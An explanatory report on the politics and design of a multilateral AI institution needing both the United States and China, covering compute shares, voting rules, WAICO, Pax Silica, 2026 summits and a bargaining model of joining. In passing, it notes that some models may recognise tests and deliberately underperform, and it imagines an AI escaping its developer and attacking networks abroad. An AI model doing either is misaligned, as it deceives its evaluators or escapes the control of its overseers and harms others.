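# Special terms for the United States and China in a multilateral AI institution

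## Why an AI institution needs both the United States and China

A multilateral institution is an organisation that several states create by agreement and run together, such as the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Since 2023, governments, companies and scholars have proposed dozens of them for artificial intelligence (AI), and most of the ambitious proposals face the same obstacle. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable AI systems, but the two governments are rivals and nobody can make either of them join. Some designers therefore propose *special terms* for the two countries, which are rights, exemptions or benefits that an institution gives to named or powerful states and not to its other members. Examples include a permanent seat on the governing council and a promise of advanced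 chips.

### What an institution could do about AI

In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans across cognitive work. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single body faded within a year. The paper predicts a loose set of overlapping institutions with different members and jobs. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts forty-nine proposals into seven models, including scientific panels, forums for agreeing on norms, and bodies that enforce restrictions, respond to emergencies, conduct joint research or distribute benefits.

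Four of these jobs matter most here. An institution can set rules, such as requiring developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. It has no authority over companies, so member states have to write the rules into their own law and apply them to developers in their territory. It can inspect, sending people or instruments to check whether members keep their promises. It can share benefits such as chips, access to models, money and training with members that lack them. And it can build AI itself, pooling members' researchers and machines in one laboratory, as European states do for particle physics at CERN.

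Scientific assessment requires much less from governments. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and its forty members, including two from the United States and two from China, serve as individuals, not delegates. Even that panel depends on what companies disclose. According to its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

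### Where the computing power and the models are

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, takes many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. These chips and the capacity they provide are usually called *compute*. The United Nations panel reported that in 2025 the United States hosted 75 per cent of the compute in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15 per cent and the rest of the world 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and all others 13, so the two countries accounted for 94 of 107.

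The compute figures are rough because they cover only known clusters, and governments have reasons to keep some machines secret. They also count machines by location, not by user, so a data centre that a Chinese company rents in Southeast Asia counts towards other countries' 10 per cent rather than China's 15. Location is still the right measure for an institution that would carry out inspections, because the state that controls the territory decides whether inspectors may enter.

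The two powers also do not hold every input. The same panel found that at each of several steps in the supply chain, one company has 80 per cent or more of the world market. ASML in Europe makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in East Asia manufactures the leading chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. A few smaller economies can therefore slow the building of advanced AI, even though they build little of it themselves.

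The size of the American lead over the best Chinese models is harder to settle, and it affects what each government could demand for joining. Some researchers measure the lead in time. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that American developers made every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models reached the same level seven months later on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. In its own tests in 2026, the US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined by April, about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly equalled an OpenAI model from the previous December, a lag of six months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported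 in *The Epoch Brief* that American models still led Epoch's index in October.

Other researchers compare scores and find little difference between the two countries' models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost completely closed. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 per cent. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. The Next Web also reports that private investors invested $285.9 billion in AI in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but these figures exclude state money, which counts for more in China.

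The choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on a public set of school mathematics contest problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, so the test could not have shown a larger lead for GPT-5.5. On a software test that CAISI had never published, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI then combined its test results using a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of success depends only on the gap between a model's ability and a question's difficulty. It estimated that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek's.

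CAISI is part of the US government, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, also acknowledges that it is behind. Its own technical paper puts the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Council also suspects that the American lead is growing, since American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. The evidence for 2026 best supports a lag of six to eight months. That estimate covers only models that companies have let others test, and a laboratory may have a stronger one that it has not shared.

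### What fails when one of them is absent

If the institution sets a limit on frontier AI and the United States does not join, three quarters of the known compute will be outside its jurisdiction, along with the developers who would reach the limit first. The limit would then apply to countries that have little frontier AI to restrain.

Suppose instead that China stays out. The members hold back the strongest laboratories in the world, and perhaps half a year later a Chinese laboratory reaches the capability that the rule was meant to prevent. It might take longer, because Chinese developers would no longer have an American leader to learn from. The members could not keep the results out at their borders either, because many of the best Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download and run them. The United Nations panel rates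 a developer's ability to prevent misuse after such a release as "almost none".

Inspection breaks down if either country stays out, since neither government is likely to open its data centres to foreigners while the other's stay closed. Sharing benefits depends much less on having both. One power with chips, models and money to give can run its own group, and both have begun to do so. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted 29 signatories of the agreement on China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and 24 of Pax Silica, the American partnership on supply chains, in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A joint laboratory falls somewhere in between. It could run without the United States, but on no more than a quarter of the compute in the UN panel's count, and whichever power stayed out would see it as an enemy project.

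An AI institution needs both the United States and China if it is to limit the most dangerous systems and prove that both sides respect those limits. It can manage with only one of them for technical standards, scientific reports and aid to poorer countries. There is a respectable case against insisting on both. The Carnegie Endowment argues that some tasks are feasible only in small coalitions of capable countries with shared aims, which can also move faster than a universal body. The United States and its allies already slow Chinese developers by restricting chip exports, which does not require Beijing's consent. But export controls do not restrict American laboratories, and they do not reveal what happens inside Chinese data centres.

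### Votes, vetoes and verification

In most global bodies each member state has one vote. A simple majority is more than half of the votes, and a *supermajority* is a higher threshold, such as two thirds or 85 per cent. A *veto* is the power of one member to stop a decision that all the others support. Some bodies act only by consensus, when no member objects, so every member in effect has a veto. Under *weighted voting* members hold unequal numbers of votes, usually according to the money they pay in, their use of the service or the size of their economies.

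Weighted voting and a supermajority rule can together create a veto that appears nowhere in the treaty. If a decision needs a fraction *q* of all votes, a member whose share is larger than 1 − *q* can stop it alone, because the others cannot reach *q* without that member. For example, a share above 15 per cent is enough when *q* is 85 per cent, and a share above one third is enough when *q* is two thirds. Like an explicit veto, this *blocking share* protects a state from decisions it dislikes but does not help it win the decisions it wants.

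*Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Usually members declare what they have, inspectors visit the declared sites, and satellites or instruments monitor them between visits. In a *challenge inspection*, one party can have inspectors sent to a site it suspects, whether or not that site was declared. With AI, compute is the natural thing to check, because a large data centre is hard to hide and the size of a training run can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Testing the finished model is less dependable because, as the United Nations panel warns, some models may recognise a test and perform below their real ability.

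A threshold based on training FLOP can burden one of the two powers more than the other, even if it is worded the same for every country. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴, a fifth as much, to train R1, released in January 2025. R1 still scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch's index (139 against 126). A rule for all training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered GPT-4 but not R1, the newer and stronger model.

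### Equal terms or special terms

If all 193 members of the United Nations joined an AI institution with one vote each, the United States and China would together have about 1 per cent of the votes, while their territory held some 90 per cent of the compute in the largest known clusters. The other members could outvote them and order American companies to share their models, or send inspectors into Chinese military laboratories. Neither government has much reason to accept that. Each will join only if membership is worth at least as much as its *outside option*, which is what it expects to get if it stays out. This requirement is called the *participation condition*, and it is harder to meet for countries with this much compute because they can do well on their own.

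Special terms make membership more valuable to the United States and China but disadvantage the other members. If both powers can veto any decision, either can stop the institution from acting against the developers most able to cause a disaster. If inspectors may not enter either country, they can inspect only the tenth of compute located elsewhere. Other governments may also question why they should accept duties from which the strongest are exempt. Many already take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 such countries, mostly in the global South.

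How much harm special terms do depends on their details. A veto over new rules does less damage than a veto over an inspector's findings, and an exemption that lapses after five years does less than a permanent one. It helps to sort special terms by what they grant. The examples here come from older institutions, and draft AI treaties combine several types.

| Kind of special term | What the favoured state gets | Example |
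|---|---|---|
| A say in decisions | A reserved seat, extra votes or a veto | Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its resolutions. |
| Lighter duties | An exemption, a looser limit or more time | The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds every party except five recognised nuclear powers to do without nuclear weapons. |
| Rights to inspect | Power to check other states' sites | Under the Antarctic Treaty only the parties with a vote may send observers to inspect any station. |
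| Material benefits | Money, technology or access to markets | The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a fund that pays developing countries' costs, China's and India's among them. |

Special terms that give a state a say in decisions or lighter duties mostly protect it from the institution. They can remove a reason to refuse, but they seldom give a state a reason to join, because it would not need that protection if it stayed out. Inspection rights and material benefits can provide a reason, because they may offer something a state cannot get alone. China cannot freely buy the best American chips, so access to them might persuade it to join. The United States already has the chips, the money and the leading models. A reliable view into Chinese data centres is one of the few things an institution could give the United States that it cannot get by itself, and China would have to agree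 to provide it.

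## What Washington and Beijing have joined, refused and founded

Governments rarely publish the terms on which they would join an institution, so their conduct is the better guide. Since 2023 the United States and China have signed several declarations on AI and held talks with each other, and each has founded its own group. None of these steps placed either country's AI under binding limits written by other states. American policy changed considerably when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025, while Chinese policy has been steadier.

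### The first declarations and talks

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed its declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to study the danger together. The declaration set no limits and assigned no one to monitor the signatories. More summits followed, and several governments opened institutes to test models. A year after Bletchley, the United States brought those institutes together in a network that did not include China.

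Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

The two presidents went a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They agreed to no inspections, and the promise probably required little change from either government, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine decide. But unlike the Bletchley declaration, it ruled out a specific use of AI.

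The Trump administration began by refusing to sign even voluntary texts. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and about sixty other signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice-President JD Vance warned the meeting that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, although the statement contained no regulation. A year later, in New Delhi, the administration signed a summit declaration, as did China and more than eighty other governments. Neither text contained concrete commitments, so the administration's different responses must be due to the wording and to who asked it to sign.

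### The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

When the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025, it also set up a Global Dialogue in which all member states discuss how to govern AI. The Assembly acted without a vote, and the United States did not block the decision. A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that Washington rejected every attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

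In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although the panel has no power over anyone. Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs even declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Washington was objecting to the UN having a role at all, and that objection is harder to meet than a complaint about the panel's powers.

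The United States still sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, well below ministerial rank, to speak at the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The adviser talked about adoption and economic growth. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the Americans argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and the Chinese presented their cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries.

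The Chinese argument suited the audience. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, machines and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. A government that wants many states on its side therefore does better to offer training and access than limits on frontier models. The Dialogue may not last long enough to rival either power's own projects, since its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

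### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed an organisation of its own on 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai along with a thirteen-point plan for governing AI. Xi promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. Chinese officials described the project as an answer to the global South's call to close the gap in access to AI, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

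Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General Guterres present. TNW lists the founders as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the Asian countries. If China is counted separately, TNW's list adds up to 29, which means the United States, Canada, Britain and every member of the European Union did not sign.

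On 31 July representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed at a meeting with China's assistant foreign minister, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the number of signatories to at least 34. Apart from China, no signatory that these accounts name has an AI developer near the frontier, so WAICO adds many governments to China's side but little compute.

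The rules of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization matter more here than its size, because they could show what privileges Beijing wants for itself in a body it leads. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works by "extensive consultation". China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds a people-centred approach, a headquarters in Shanghai and the aim of steering AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". Its summary of the agreement does not cover voting, budget contributions or council seats, so it is still unclear whether China has a reserved seat or extra votes.

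It probably has neither, at least on paper. China has presented WAICO to developing countries as a body of equals, and a formal privilege for the founder would contradict that. The language of consultation also suggests decisions by consensus. But a host government can have considerable influence without an extra vote. If China pays most of the budget, lends most of the staff and supplies the models and training that members joined for, few of them will want to defy it. Once public, the finance rules will probably show more about Chinese control than the voting rules.

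Entry looks easy. The design that China proposed was open to any sovereign state, with no test of its political values, and the range of countries that signed in July is consistent with that. This openness is the main finding of a comparison by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a group of researchers mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They coded fifteen AI bodies and texts from public documents, including WAICO as China had proposed it before the signing. For each one they recorded who may join, and they gave it a score for breadth from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership. They also judged how strongly it stressed seven families of principles, scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these into an index of orientation:

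orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2.0 on orientation and 1.00 on breadth. The European Union's AI Act was at the other end of the orientation scale, at −2.0, and the Bletchley summit scored −1.0. A statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies matched WAICO's +2.0 but scored only 0.40 on breadth because BRICS limits its membership. Guey and colleagues conclude that only WAICO and an earlier Chinese declaration from 2023 combine universal entry with an agenda of sovereignty and development. They read WAICO as an attempt to build a second pole in AI governance, since none of the eight Western-led bodies in the sample received the top score for closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

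The index is skewed because it adds three items and subtracts two, so a body that fully stressed all five principles would score +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics scored +1.0 with a breadth of 1.00, which puts it nearer to WAICO than the claim of an almost empty corner suggests. On a balanced scale, UNESCO would be in the middle, and the UN's panel and Dialogue, which scored 0.0, would lean towards rights and safety. Among the universal bodies, WAICO would still be the furthest out. The ranking also compares WAICO's founding statement with negotiated legal texts for several other bodies, and founding statements tend to promise more.

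Guey and colleagues separately scored each body's formal structure, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. In June, WAICO scored 1 out of 5, tied for last. The July agreement supplies a list of members and perhaps some of the other features. But WAICO has no known power to limit what any member's developers do, and China gave up no freedom over its own AI by founding it.

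### Pax Silica

The American counterpart, Pax Silica, is about supply chains. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Its founding signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research institute (ITIF (2026)). Ten more joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, and ITIF counted 25 by August.

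| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | China | United States |
| Legal form | Intergovernmental organisation with a founding agreement | Partnership with a non-binding declaration |
| Signatories in mid-2026 | 29, then at least 34 | 24, then 25 |
| Main offer to members | Access to AI, training and a voice in its governance | Investment and secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy |
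| Limits on members' frontier AI | None known | None |

The European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Chile were among those that joined Pax Silica in June. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) records the EU's signature. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement. The group thus covers the home governments of Nvidia, ASML and TSMC, the companies that dominate the chip supply chain. China has no such hold over the supply of advanced chips, so Pax Silica, despite having fewer signatories, gives the United States far more leverage over frontier AI than WAICO gives China.

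At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement on AI policy. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department also planned three awards of between $1 million and $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports.

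The group became more protective in November 2026, when ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. A photograph caption in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed to protect the goods, software and know-how in the AI supply chain, along with ports, communications and energy supplies, according to the State Department's account in Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026). A reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the declaration on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it, as Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026)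 reported.

Countries can still join both groups. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement and the Pax Silica declaration within a month. Neither group requires its members to avoid the other, and a government that wants both Chinese models and American investment can have them for now.

### The 2026 summits and the incident channel

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI without giving a date. But the United States had issued no similar statement when the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington, in the first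 such talks since Trump returned to office.

Those talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a meeting on trade. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end. But both governments had assigned AI to their senior economic officials, who also negotiate over tariffs and chips, so either side can link progress on AI safety to a trade dispute.

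Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In the passage quoted by IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". They also agreed to set up a channel for SI incidents. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), includes both the dialogue and the channel but uses the term "artificial intelligence", and puts the next round in November.

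The two governments' texts match in substance but differ on the name. The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese announcement kept the old term, as did Xinhua's account of the leaders' next meeting in November. The difference matters because nobody has yet built superintelligence in the usual sense, so a promise about "SI" could cover every chatbot or nothing that exists today. A treaty would have to settle what the term covers, which the two governments did not do in their first joint effort on the subject.

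The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and began attacking networks abroad, a quick message could persuade the other side that it was an accident and not an act of war. But the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that they had specified neither that nor what each would tell the other. By mid-November they had still not made public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). For now, each government decides for itself when to use the channel, so the agreement does not require either to disclose anything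 it wants to keep secret.

Bessent described a slightly larger programme in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models. Shared testing methods could help a later institution, because inspectors need an agreed way to measure what a model can do. Trump had been less enthusiastic in September, when he approved the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

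Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that it was their third meeting of the year and came amid new friction over American restrictions on chips. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the wider APEC meeting the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

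The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Reuters reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). If both governments meant it, the agreement goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would also be a partial reversal. In February 2026 both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain, where 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The two governments may find it easier to make such a promise to each other than to a large group of smaller states.

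However, Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only the general phrase about human control and does not mention military operations. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, which Xinhua does not mention either. There is no common text, so the only evidence for the military pledge is one American official's description of a conversation.

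It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The leaders' meeting may have been that round. IANS had read the September fact sheet that way, and Bessent also pointed to Shenzhen in his speech. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in Caixin on 24 November, still described the round as set for that month and reported no outcome. Abiri called the incident channel a good first step but noted that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That conversation would be harder because it concerns limits on companies, not messages between officials. Trump and Xi will have another chance to begin it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

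### Has either accepted a binding limit?

The best counterexample is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Biden administration signed it in September 2024, although the United States does not belong to the Council, which is run by its 46 European member states. But American diplomats had helped write the treaty. Its final text exempts national security and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, an option Washington had sought. The United States is not bound by the convention because it has not ratified it, and the convention does not limit how powerful a model anyone may build.

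The EU's AI Act is another kind of exception, a limit set by others that does reach frontier companies. American and Chinese developers that sell their models in the European Union have to follow it, whether or not Washington and Beijing consent. Because the Act works through access to a rich market, it cannot reach a model that a developer keeps for its own use or its government's.

No comparable case exists on the Chinese side. China votes for UN bodies on AI and signs most voluntary declarations, but this does not show that it is readier to accept international rules. A country loses nothing by supporting multilateral talks if it expects to be outvoted rarely and has seen no binding proposal come close to adoption. China's own treaty on AI is the WAICO agreement, and it has said more publicly about that organisation's ideals than about any duty it accepts there.

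American resistance also has a domestic side. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. A treaty requiring approval for large training runs would therefore demand more of American companies than the order does, and the administration would have to persuade its supporters to accept from an international body a kind of rule it has refused to impose at home.

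All this evidence concerns the offers that governments have received so far, which have been poor. Nobody has yet offered either president an institution that would limit his country's AI but give him in return a veto, better chips or a reliable way to see into the other country's data centres. The Lima statement, and the Shenzhen pledge if it holds, suggest that each government will restrict itself when the other does the same and no third country is in charge. Special terms would have to preserve as much of that arrangement as possible inside a body with many members.

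## When joining is worth more than staying out

A government invited to join an AI institution has to compare joining with racing the other power. If it races, it may win most of the benefits of AI, or both countries may suffer a disaster. If both join, each accepts limits and an agreed share of the benefits, and the chance of disaster should be smaller. Simple algebra shows when joining is better for one government and when it can be better for both.

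### The participation condition in numbers

Count all the benefits that advanced AI could bring as 1. Let *w* be the share that a state expects to get by racing, and *s* the share it would get inside the institution. Let r_race be the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe that destroys the benefits for everyone, and r_join the chance of the same catastrophe if both powers join. Racing is then worth w(1 − r_race), which is the state's share multiplied by the chance that anything is left to share. Joining is worth s(1 − r_join). The state joins if

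s(1 − r_join) ≥ w(1 − r_race)

Dividing both sides by (1 − r_join) gives the smallest share it would accept:

minimum s = w(1 − r_race) / (1 − r_join)

The United States and China each have a minimum, and both shares come out of the same total, so together they cannot exceed 1. A deal therefore exists only if

(w_US + w_China) × (1 − r_race) / (1 − r_join) ≤ 1

If the two governments agreed about who would win the race, their values of *w* would add up to 1 at most. Any institution that reduced the risk at all would then leave both better off under some division. The difficulty is that each *w* is a government's own forecast, and if the governments are optimistic, their forecasts can add up to more than 1.

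In a hypothetical example, the United States expects 80 per cent of the benefits from racing and China expects 40 per cent. Both are optimistic, and their expected shares add up to 120 per cent.

| Case | r_race | r_join | Minimum share, US | Minimum share, China | Sum | Does a deal exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both think racing fairly safe | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 1.10 | No |
| Both think racing dangerous | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.92 | Yes |
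| Racing dangerous, institution weak | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 1.06 | No |
| Only the US thinks racing dangerous | US 0.25, China 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.98 | Yes, barely |
| Only China thinks racing dangerous | US 0.10, China 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.04 | No |

When both governments put the risk of racing at 10 per cent, no division of the benefits satisfies them both. A deal becomes possible at roughly 18 per cent, and at 25 per cent about 8 per cent of the benefits is left to bargain over.

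Most special terms work by changing *s*. If both governments think racing is dangerous, an equal split would fail because the United States would refuse any share below 0.61, but terms that gave it between 0.61 and 0.69 would bring in both. If both think racing is fairly safe, special terms cannot help, because raising one power's share lowers the other's. The designers would first have to change the forecasts or the risks. Inspection rights are a partial exception, because they benefit the state that holds them and also lower r_join by making cheating harder. In the case of the weak institution, where members could cheat so easily that a 15 per cent risk remained, no deal would be possible even though both governments feared the race.

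The two powers also have to leave some of the benefits for the other members. If the institution gave those members 10 per cent, the United States and China would have 0.90 to divide, slightly less than the 0.92 they need when both think racing is dangerous. Offering more to poorer countries can therefore keep out one of the powers the institution most needs.

When the two governments judge the danger differently, the fears of the more confident one do more to make a deal possible, because its discount for risk applies to a larger expected prize. In the example, a deal is just possible if only the United States is worried, but not if only China is.

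This analysis depends on strong assumptions. The formula treats each country as a single decision-maker that cares only about its average outcome, decides once and keeps its promises. It also assumes that the total benefits are the same with or without an institution. Limits on training would probably delay some benefits and make a deal harder to reach, while ending duplicated spending would make one easier.

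The result depends most on the assumption that catastrophe is worth zero, which treats losing everything as no worse than never having had AI. If leaders instead consider a catastrophe as bad as the whole prize is good, its value is −1. Even with a 10 per cent risk from racing, the minimum shares then fall to about 0.65 and 0.29, which makes a deal possible. A government's view of how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore matter as much as its estimate of how likely one is.

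### Optimism, secrets and promises

The condition resembles an older result about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. In his example, two states bargain over $100, and each may instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split between $31 and $69. But if each is sure it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. In an AI race, the chance of catastrophe corresponds to the $20, because it is a loss both sides could avoid by agreeing.

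Fearon then asked how rational governments could both be so confident. Governments with the same facts should reach the same forecast, so a rational disagreement has to come from private information. Talking does not easily resolve the disagreement, because each side gains from appearing stronger than it is. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how well its army could fight. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

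A government whose laboratories have a powerful unreleased model is in a similar position. It could lower its rival's expectations by demonstrating the model, but a convincing demonstration might reveal how to build one. Merely announcing the model would not be convincing, because a bluffing government would make the same announcement. An institution could help even before it settled any question of votes or chips. If both powers trusted its tests, their forecasts would move closer together and the sum of the two *w*s would fall.

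Even if states shared the same facts, they would still face what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Suppose one state knows its rival will be much stronger next year. The rival may promise to keep to today's division, but it will be able to demand more and nobody will be able to stop it. The first state may then prefer to act now. In the participation condition, *s* is therefore only a promised share, which a state will discount if AI is about to shift the balance of power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to superintelligence and finds the commitment problem more dangerous. It warns of a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state achieves superintelligence.

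Some people think that superintelligence cannot be divided, because the first state to build it would dominate the rest. Fearon doubted that many disputes are truly indivisible, since states can pay each other or link one issue to another. Powell (2006) went further in *War as a Commitment Problem* and argued that supposed indivisibility is itself a commitment problem. On that view, a winner could share the gains of superintelligence but could not convince the loser beforehand that it would.

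An agreement's design affects how tempting it is to break. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* models two blocs that can restart the race after signing. The most stable agreement is the one that least increases the first defector's chance of winning. An agreement that only verifies what each side does with its own computers may look fragile by that test, since a state could switch quickly from permitted work to a forbidden training run. An agreement is also more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a state that leaves gives up more safety.

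### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

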